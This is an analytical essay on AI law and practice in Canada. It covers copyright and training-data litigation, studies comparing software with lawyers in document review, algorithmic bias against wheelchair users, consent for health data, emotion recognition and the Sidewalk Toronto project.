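Catherine Lacavera, who directed intellectual property and litigation at Google, thought AI was at a crossroads but intellectual property was not. She thought any problems with software patents also applied to AI, and that privacy and abuse were harder problems. She cited Google's commitment not to allow its AI to be used for weapons or surveillance, which the company dropped from its principles in 2025. Under existing law, the café owner would own the fox if she had contributed enough to it, and otherwise nobody would. Green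 agreed that "we're in good hands" with the current statutes, at least for now. That result would do little harm to either company, since both sold software and computing, held many patents and did not depend on owning individual pictures. The panel did not include a small illustration studio that used AI, which might have answered differently.

Maya Medeiros, a partner at Norton Rose Fulbright, focused more on how companies work together. She suggested "freedom to operate licensing", in which partners hold rights mainly to stop others from shutting them out. In 2018 she had given more detailed advice on contracts between data suppliers and AI companies. The supplier usually wants to control access to its data set and get the data back when the contract ends, while the AI company wants to keep what it gains by combining several sources. She recommended stating clearly in the contract who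 owns what, advised against co-ownership, and described a trend towards paying data suppliers a share of the revenue from the finished tool. The picture program's terms could likewise assign the fox to the café owner, but this would not help her against the rival, who has not signed any contract.

### Decisions on authorship and inventorship

Canada has registered a copyright in *Suryast* that names an AI program as co-author. The Indian lawyer Ankit Sahni made the picture in part by having the program restyle his photograph of a sunset. The registration is weak evidence of what the law is, because the Canadian office does not check whether a claimed author qualifies. A legal clinic at the University of Ottawa challenged the registration in the Federal Court in 2024, and Lenczner Slaght expected a decision in 2026. However the court rules, the eight words about the fox would probably not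 be enough, because Canadian copyright requires an author's skill and judgment.

The Canadian position on inventions is clearer. In June 2025 the Commissioner of Patents refused an application from Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who had named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. The Commissioner held that an inventor must be human. American courts had already rejected Thaler's patent applications for the same reason.

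Thaler also argued for something close to "AI for hire" in the American courts. He applied for copyright in a picture, named his machine as its author and claimed to own the picture as an employer owns an employee's work. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work must have a human author, even under the rule on employees' work. The US Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that prompts alone do not normally give a user enough control to be the author, so the rival could copy the fox in the United States.

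The premise of the 2018 panel has therefore held up well in North America, and Lacavera was right that courts could manage with existing law. The people who have to sort the works still face practical difficulties. In October 2026, Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats* reported that the national library had changed its policy to limit ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, for AI-created books.

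### Copying works to train AI

Training usually begins with copying. In text and data mining, a company copies works in bulk so that software can extract patterns from them. This copying infringes copyright unless the owners agree or an exception applies.

Under fair dealing, Canada's main exception, the copying must be for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research, private study, education, criticism or news reporting, and it must also be fair. Norton Rose Fulbright, Medeiros's firm, lists six factors that courts use to decide fairness: the purpose of the copying, its character, its amount, the nature of the work, the available alternatives and the effect on the work. American fair use has similar factors but no closed list of purposes. An AI company in Canada would probably argue that training is research, a term the Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted broadly enough to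 include research for profit.

IP Osgoode warned in its description of the 2019 panel on data barriers that if an AI's input infringes copyright, its output "may follow suit". The panel, which had no speaker representing authors or publishers, was to consider fair dealing, a special statute for AI and a specific exception for data mining.

Green mainly argued that a photograph can be used as a work or as data. A magazine that prints a photograph of a fox uses it as a work, because readers look at it. If a company uses the photograph and a million others to train software to recognise foxes, it is using the photograph as data and has no interest in what the photographer expressed. Green wanted a "right to learn" and pointed to Israel's fair use exception as one way for copyright law to allow machine learning.

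This distinction fits the recognition software of 2019 well. But the company copies the whole photograph in either case, so in Canada the distinction could only help to show that the copying was fair. It fits picture generators badly, because they can produce new pictures of foxes that compete with the photographer's. Some models can also reproduce what they trained on. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that the European exception for data mining did not cover this. Microsoft invested US$1 billion in OpenAI four months after the panel, which increased its own stake in the question.

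Paul Gagnon was legal counsel at Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI products for businesses. He pointed out that having access to data doesn't mean being allowed to use it. Anyone may be able to download a set of photographs, for example, but a company can't train a product on it if it is licensed "for academic use only". Gagnon and Misha Benjamin discussed the same problem in Canadian IP voices' podcast *How to protect training data*. The Montreal Data License, a paper recommended in the podcast's notes, classifies the uses a data licence can permit. A standard licence would be most useful to small companies, which can't pay a lawyer to read the terms of every data set.

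Dov Greenbaum of Reichman University told the 2018 panel that American copyright does not ordinarily protect raw data, but that an owner can put them behind a digital lock or keep them as a trade secret. He thought the real value was in the analysis, and gave the example of Celera Genomics, which released its genetic data for free. According to Koukio's summary, these data cost US$3 billion, but that is the usual figure for the public Human Genome Project, and Celera spent far less.

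Gagnon was less reliable on Europe, at least as IP Osgoode's student writers reported him. They wrote that Europe exempted data mining under fair dealing, and that this benefited only researchers, not commercial institutions. EU law has no concept of fair dealing, although the United Kingdom, then still a member, had an exception for non-commercial research. The European Parliament approved a new copyright directive five days after the panel, and the Council of the EU followed in April. Article 3 covers only research organisations and cultural institutions, but Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the owner can do this with a machine-readable notice. Negotiators had settled the text in February, so the panel could have discussed the general exception and its opt-out.

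Momin Malik, a data scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave Google Books as an example of a company that got past copyright by making agreements with publishers. He left out the authors' lawsuit, which is more important. Google settled with the publishers in 2012, after a court rejected a broader settlement in 2011, but the authors kept suing. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that scanning whole books to make them searchable, and showing short extracts, was fair use. This ruling supports Green's distinction much better than the agreements do, because Google copied the books mainly to provide information about them. It does not settle whether copying books for software that writes books is fair use.

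### The law on training in 2025 and 2026

No Canadian court appears to have decided whether training an AI model is fair dealing. On a related question, the Federal Court held in 2024 that Parks Canada staff could share a password to read a news site's articles. According to the Canadian intellectual property firm Smart & Biggar, the Federal Court of Appeal set aside the lower court's declarations in 2026, and it is unclear whether later courts can rely on the reasoning.

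A group of news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 for training ChatGPT on their articles, and most of the argument so far has been about location. OpenAI replied that it was not located in the province and had done the collecting and training elsewhere, according to Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. The Ontario Superior Court decided in 2025 that it could hear the case. The copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) noted that the judge had not resolved whether the Copyright Act applies to OpenAI's conduct. The Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the plaintiffs.

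Eleven days later the Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit because Llama was trained* (2026) explains that the court did so because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama model in the United States. Similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The plaintiff in British Columbia alleges that Meta downloaded millions of pirated books, according to Law360 Canada's *Canadian author files class action against Meta for allegedly training AI*.

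The two November decisions are compatible, since a court can have jurisdiction over a claim that later fails because the statute does not apply abroad. If other courts follow the Federal Court, Canadian copyright will mainly restrict companies that train in Canada, an odd result for a government trying to build its own AI industry. Gagnon's point about permission may then matter more than Green's about data. The publishers are also suing for breach of contract, and a claim that OpenAI broke the terms of their websites may depend less on where its computers were.

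VerticalScope sued OpenAI for allegedly infringing copyright by scraping content, which Mach (2026) called only the second known Canadian copyright claim against OpenAI outside the class actions (*VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content*). News publishers sued Anthropic in Ontario in October (The Canadian Press, 2026, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*).

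American judges have ruled on the merits, with mixed results. In June 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, Judge Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in the same week, but Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Authors’ Copyright Lawsuit Against Meta Over AI Training* (2025) quotes him as saying that the 13 authors "made the wrong arguments" and that the ruling did not make Meta's conduct lawful. They had offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution, in which AI-generated books flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones. Market dilution is the weak point in Green's distinction, because software can use a book purely as data and still damage the market for it. The US government sided with OpenAI against the New York Times in September 2026, according to AFP's *U.S.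 government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the law was still unsettled in November.

Canada's government has consulted on the question but has not changed the law. In a consultation that ended in January 2024, Google said that existing exceptions cover training but asked for an explicit one, while the Toronto AI company Cohere asked for a clear statement that training does not infringe. Creators wanted the opposite, and in April 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee sided with them, recommending that companies get an author's consent before training, according to The Canadian Press' *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026). That is stricter than the European rule, which in effect treats owners as having agreed unless they object.

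The strategy followed on 4 June. The AI minister had promised the previous summer that it would address copyright, but the word does not appear in its 50 pages, as Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026) pointed out. News and cultural groups then asked the government to follow Australia in ruling out a broad exception for text and data mining, so that a licensing market could develop.

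Requiring companies to disclose which works are in their training data is a smaller reform that might come first. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposed this in a federal consultation on AI transparency that closed in September. Under either an opt-in or an opt-out, an illustrator needs this disclosure to check whether a company has respected her choice.

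## Experiments and reports from practice

### Lawyers and software on the Enron emails

Maura Grossman told the 2018 conference that software is better than lawyers at finding the relevant documents in a lawsuit, which was the best-tested claim anyone made on stage. In the United States, each side has to search its own files and hand over whatever the other side is entitled to see. At a New York law firm, Grossman once had five lawyers to read millions of documents. She turned to technology-assisted review, in which people judge a small part of the collection and machine learning sorts the rest.

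According to a report of the talk in The Lawyer's Daily, she and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, took 896,000 documents from the litigation over Enron, the collapsed energy company. They gave the same five requests to law students, contract lawyers and algorithms, and compared how well they did.

The published study is a little different. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), Grossman and Cormack reanalysed a 2009 exercise with 836,165 documents rather than staging a contest themselves. TREC, a US government program that compares search methods, ran the exercise. Cormack's group at the University of Waterloo had entered it and handled four of the five requests with machine learning. H5, a San Francisco firm, handled the fifth, mainly with many very precise search queries. The students and lawyers judged samples of about 7,000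 documents rather than the whole collection, and Grossman and Cormack used these samples to estimate how the reviewers would have done on all of it.

The study mainly measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a review finds, and precision is the share of its picks that are relevant. Suppose 100 emails out of 1,000 are relevant, and a reviewer picks 150, of which 75 are relevant. Her recall is 75%, because she found 75 of the 100 relevant emails. Her precision is 50%, because only 75 of her 150 picks were relevant.

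| Request about | Manual reviewers | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
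| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software's advantage in precision is far too large to be due to chance. Its average advantage in recall is not statistically significant, and people had slightly higher recall on two of the requests. The assisted teams clearly saved labour, since they read an average of 1.9% of the collection.

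The students' 5% on the first request reflects ordinary human error, not gross incompetence, because relevant documents were so rare. The study's figures imply that about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant to that request. A reviewer who wrongly accepted 4% of the rest would select more than 30,000 irrelevant documents.

Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams in the exercise because those two were the most likely to beat manual review. They disclosed this and corrected their statistics for it. Their result therefore shows, as they set out to prove, that a good assisted review can beat a manual one, but it is weak evidence of how the average product performs. The scoring may also have favoured the teams, because they could appeal a reviewer's judgment to a senior lawyer, whose ruling was final, while the reviewers could not appeal. Grossman and Cormack, however, thought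 the mistakes left after the appeals mostly helped the manual reviewers.

They also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. By their count, 65% were plain mistakes and 4% were debatable. In one document, an Enron employee asks a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. A professional had marked it as irrelevant to the football request, which seems to be the reviewer's mistake rather than a problem with the scoring.

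American judges noticed the study quickly. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, lists decisions from 2012 onwards, beginning with one by Andrew Peck, a New York magistrate judge who had commented on a draft. Law firms were slower, and Grossman told the conference that she had underestimated how many people earn money from document review.

### Language models in document review

Law firms now have generative AI to consider as well. Grossman, Cormack and Baron argued in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes* (2024) that nobody would know whether language models work for this task until someone tested a well-defined, repeatable method against a benchmark.

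The American law firm Redgrave LLP ran a test of this kind in 2026 on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. The firm deliberately made the test difficult by requiring relevant documents to bear on compliance with the law as well as mention opioids or drug promotion. It reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, compared with 64% for an older machine-learning tool working with a team of junior lawyers. The generative tool's precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39%.

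Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and concluded that the two headline figures measure different tasks. In the older process, junior lawyers could reject documents the software had selected, while the generative process had no such review. With this review in both processes, the older tool finds 64% of the relevant documents and the generative one 59.5%. Without it in either, the figures are 97% and 88%. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the older tool had by then selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents.

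Cormack and Grossman also trained a method of their own on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It did about as well as the generative tool and ran in seconds on ordinary computers. They have an obvious interest in this result, though the data came from Redgrave. All the recall figures rest on 73 relevant documents that one expert found in a random sample of 1,000, so the generative tool's true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. The junior lawyers rejected a third of the documents that the expert accepted, so a tool's score depends partly on whose judgment of relevance it follows. In this one case, generative AI was about as good as well-run older software.

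### Trusting algorithms too little or too much

According to IP Osgoode's *AI for Social Good*, Grossman concluded from her experience that people hold an algorithm to a much higher standard than they hold a lawyer, doctor or pilot, and remember its one error. She thought the legal system was passing up cheaper and more accurate work as a result. Deirdre Mulligan had warned of the opposite problem on an earlier panel that day, saying that professionals defer to flawed algorithms.

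Grossman liked to ask lawyers who found algorithms too risky whether they ever got on an airplane. She said that a human flies the plane for only four minutes, and that almost all accidents happen in those minutes or when the human takes over. Neither account of the talk gives a source for these figures. The comparison is also unfair to pilots, who do most of their hands-on flying at take-off and landing, when flying is most dangerous whoever is in control.

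As a remedy, she proposed giving people back some control, even if the algorithm became less accurate. The Redgrave data give an idea of how much accuracy could be lost. When the junior lawyers had the final say over the generative tool, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%, at least by the expert's standard.

Grossman and Mulligan can both be right, partly because Grossman recommended algorithms for "certain low risk situations", while Mulligan was talking about hospitals and criminal courts. It also matters whether anyone can see the mistakes. A lawyer who doubts the software can take a random sample of the documents it rejected and count how many it should have kept. A judge who refuses bail on an algorithm's advice never learns whether the accused would have come back for trial, and so may trust a bad algorithm for years without seeing any evidence against it.

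Lawyers can now trust the same product both too little and too much, for example by refusing to let it sort emails but filing a chronology it produced that nobody has checked. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* points out that the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no labels, but the same licence also covers summaries, chronologies and case narratives. Lawyers already use these in live cases, although nobody has tested them in a comparable way. Citations are of limited help because, as Grossman has observed, they show that the software looked at the right document but not whether it understood it.

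### People whom systems fail

Much of the evidence on bias was weaker. Besides the cameras that misread Taiwanese faces, Ryan Calo mentioned taps and hand dryers that do not always detect the hands of people of colour, because the makers had calibrated them to white hands. He called the evidence on taps and dryers "anecdotal". Anecdotes can show that a failure can happen, but not how often. The taps may not involve AI, since a simple light sensor can fail in the same way.

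Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, described simulations in which a self-driving car hit a pedestrian who was moving backwards because of her disability. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the disability-rights group DREDF, describes what seems to be the same test. A researcher showed a model images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on through the intersection. DREDF calls this kind of evidence anecdotal. It comes from one woman and a simulation, so it does not show how often such accidents happen on real roads.

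Treviranus blamed the statistical habit of discarding unusual cases as "noise". Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips of pedestrians, and five of them show someone moving backwards in a wheelchair. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error. A model that gets all five wrong can still be right 99.95% of the time, so correcting them would hardly improve its score, and a developer who checks only the total won't notice the problem. Some developers also delete odd-looking clips before training, assuming they are recording errors. The model then has no examples of such a person to learn from. On the road, it may treat her as what she most resembles, perhaps a wheelchair user heading away from the crossing, and predict that she will roll out of the car's path.

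With ten times as many clips from the same streets, people like her would still make up only 0.05% of the data. It would help more to test the model separately on unusual pedestrians and to make the car brake for anything it can't identify. Braking matters more, because no collection of clips will include everybody.

David Lepofsky, who taught at Osgoode, compared AI to buildings whose designers had forgotten people outside the norm. Brandie Nonnecke was more hopeful. She said AI could locate human trafficking, reduce bias in job applications and detect discrimination by the police, though IP Osgoode's summary gives no results for these uses. She also said developers easily pass on their own biases through the data, and she wanted more varied teams to design these systems. Someone who uses a wheelchair might well have thought of the woman moving backwards, but the team would still have to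 change how it scores the model.

Guy Seidman, a law professor at Reichman University, told the same panel that people drive so badly that society should get rid of regular cars. He may be right about the average driver, but a fleet of self-driving cars could halve total deaths and still make the roads more dangerous for wheelchair users, and a national accident figure would not show this.

Vera Roberts of Treviranus's centre spoke about the same subject in 2022. According to Yu and Chen's *AI for the Future of Urban Development*, she said that developers train AI mostly on data about "normal people". Data that do include people with disabilities usually record only that they differ from the standard population. A model trained on such data could learn that the woman in the wheelchair is unusual without learning how she moves.

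### Health data

Jonathan Penney, a law professor at Dalhousie University, opened the 2019 conference by arguing that data had mattered more than the AI systems themselves. He cited Alexander Wissner-Gross, who had looked at 30 years of advances in AI and credited them largely to the arrival of large datasets. IP Osgoode's summary gives two of the examples. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used 8.6 million Wikipedia articles, and Google's GoogLeNet learned to classify objects in 2014 from 1.5 million images in the ImageNet collection. Both numbers come only from that summary, and the first is doubtful because the English Wikipedia had fewer than four million articles in 2011.

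The examples show that large datasets were necessary, but not that data mattered more than method. GoogLeNet won a competition in which its rivals could train on the same images, so the images can't explain why it won.

Two speakers from SickKids described what they wanted to do with the large amount of data that hospitals hold. Ronald Cohn told the 2018 conference that AI could identify environmental risks early and reach diagnoses that might take a very experienced doctor years. He was speaking about the tools in general, and IP Osgoode reports no error rates or patient numbers from the hospital.

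Ian Stedman explained in 2019 why the data are hard to use. In an ordinary clinical study, researchers have a plan that states the purpose, the patients they need and the results they hope for, so they can tell a patient what she is agreeing to. AI researchers often search existing records for patterns instead. A hospital might X-ray a child's broken wrist, and ten years later somebody might find that such images contain early signs of a bone disease. The hospital could not have asked the parents to consent to that research at the time, because nobody had thought of it.

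The hospital could ask parents to agree to future research in general, but they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. It could trace every family and ask again, but this is expensive and misses families who have moved. Or it could remove the names and let an ethics board decide on the families' behalf. That is probably the most practical choice for old records, though someone may still be able to work out whose record it is. SickKids set up a task force to consider data governance, infrastructure and ethics before it adopted new AI tools. YFile, York University's news site, reports that Stedman later joined researchers at SickKids in developing software that makes children's data easier to reuse while protecting their identities.

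On the 2019 health panel, Victor Garcia, who ran a company called ABCLive, said that Humber River Hospital in Toronto had used data analytics to increase its efficiency by 40%. His talk seems to be the only source for the figure, and IP Osgoode's summary does not explain what the hospital measured. He could have meant that the hospital took 40% less time to prepare a bed or that it treated 40% more patients with the same staff, which would be a far greater improvement. Nobody can use the figure without knowing what he meant and what else changed at the hospital.

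Kang Lee demonstrated his own product in his keynote. IP Osgoode's *Affective Artificial Intelligence & Law* identifies him as co-founder and chief science officer of NuraLogix, whose phone app records video of the user's face. Blood under the skin slightly changes the colour of the light the face reflects, and the change follows the heartbeat. Lee's software extracts this signal from the video, and a trained model then estimates the user's stress, health and emotions.

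Measuring a pulse this way is well established, because each heartbeat changes the colour directly. Blood pressure is harder to estimate. Lee and colleagues published a test of it later in 2019, but the test was not independent and included only people with normal blood pressure. A model can do fairly well on such a group by guessing close to the average, and the people who most need the app have abnormal readings. Emotion is even harder to estimate, because fear, anger and climbing stairs can all make the heart beat faster. Lee also claimed that the best AI lacked the emotional intelligence of a two-year-old, but offered no test to compare the two.

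Later events bear more on the uses of emotion recognition than on Lee's method. Slaw reports that Britain's Network Rail secretly used Amazon software in 2024 to scan passengers for emotional responses, partly to increase its advertising revenue. The European Union has since banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Smart cities and Sidewalk Toronto

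The passengers at those stations had no chance to refuse, and the last panel in 2019 discussed the same problem for a whole neighbourhood, Quayside. In October 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, had become the partner of Waterfront Toronto, a public development corporation, for the 12-acre site. Sidewalk Labs planned self-driving vehicles, timber towers and sensors that would collect data for the neighbourhood's services.

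Jeff Lehman, the mayor of Barrie, Ontario, thought that people could consent to this kind of collection, but he wanted the data to stay in Canada so that the national government could set the rules. He also recommended assessing how each new technology affects privacy. Natasha Tusikov, a social scientist at York, asked who should own and control the data. She observed that Waterfront Toronto was an expert in land development, not intellectual property.

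Tusikov had the better argument on consent. A patient can refuse to join a study, but someone who has to cross a square on her way to work can't refuse the sensors in it. Tusikov made this case at greater length in a 2020 book chapter, which Malone (2021), in *Smart Cities in Canada*, called the best in the collection. Lehman's other condition had a legal problem because, as Malone notes, the new North American trade agreement stops Canada from requiring companies to keep data in the country. The agreement exempts government procurement, so a city could perhaps have put the requirement in a contract.

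The documents support Tusikov's doubts about Waterfront Toronto. *Urbanism Under Google* (Goodman and Powles, 2019) cites Ontario's auditor general, who found that the corporation had contacted Sidewalk Labs in June 2016, months before it invited proposals in March 2017. Its board had only a few days to study the first agreement before voting on it. The partners then released only a short summary of the agreement, and Ontario had no policy for such a project. Malone adds that the agreement let Sidewalk help write the privacy and data-sharing rules that would apply to it. Ann Cavoukian, who had joined Sidewalk Labs to advise on privacy and praised the project at first, resigned in October 2018 over privacy concerns.

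Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020. Its chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, blamed the "unprecedented economic uncertainty" of the pandemic, while some of the project's opponents treated the withdrawal as a victory. Both explanations are plausible, since Google's parent company was having a bad quarter and had spent more than two years in a public fight over a small piece of land. Because the company left before building the neighbourhood, nobody found out whether the sensors would have improved services enough to justify collecting the data.

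Canadian cities continued to buy such technology on a smaller scale. At the 2022 conference, Zachary Spicer, who teaches public policy at York, warned that municipalities often lack the staff and skills to judge what they are buying.
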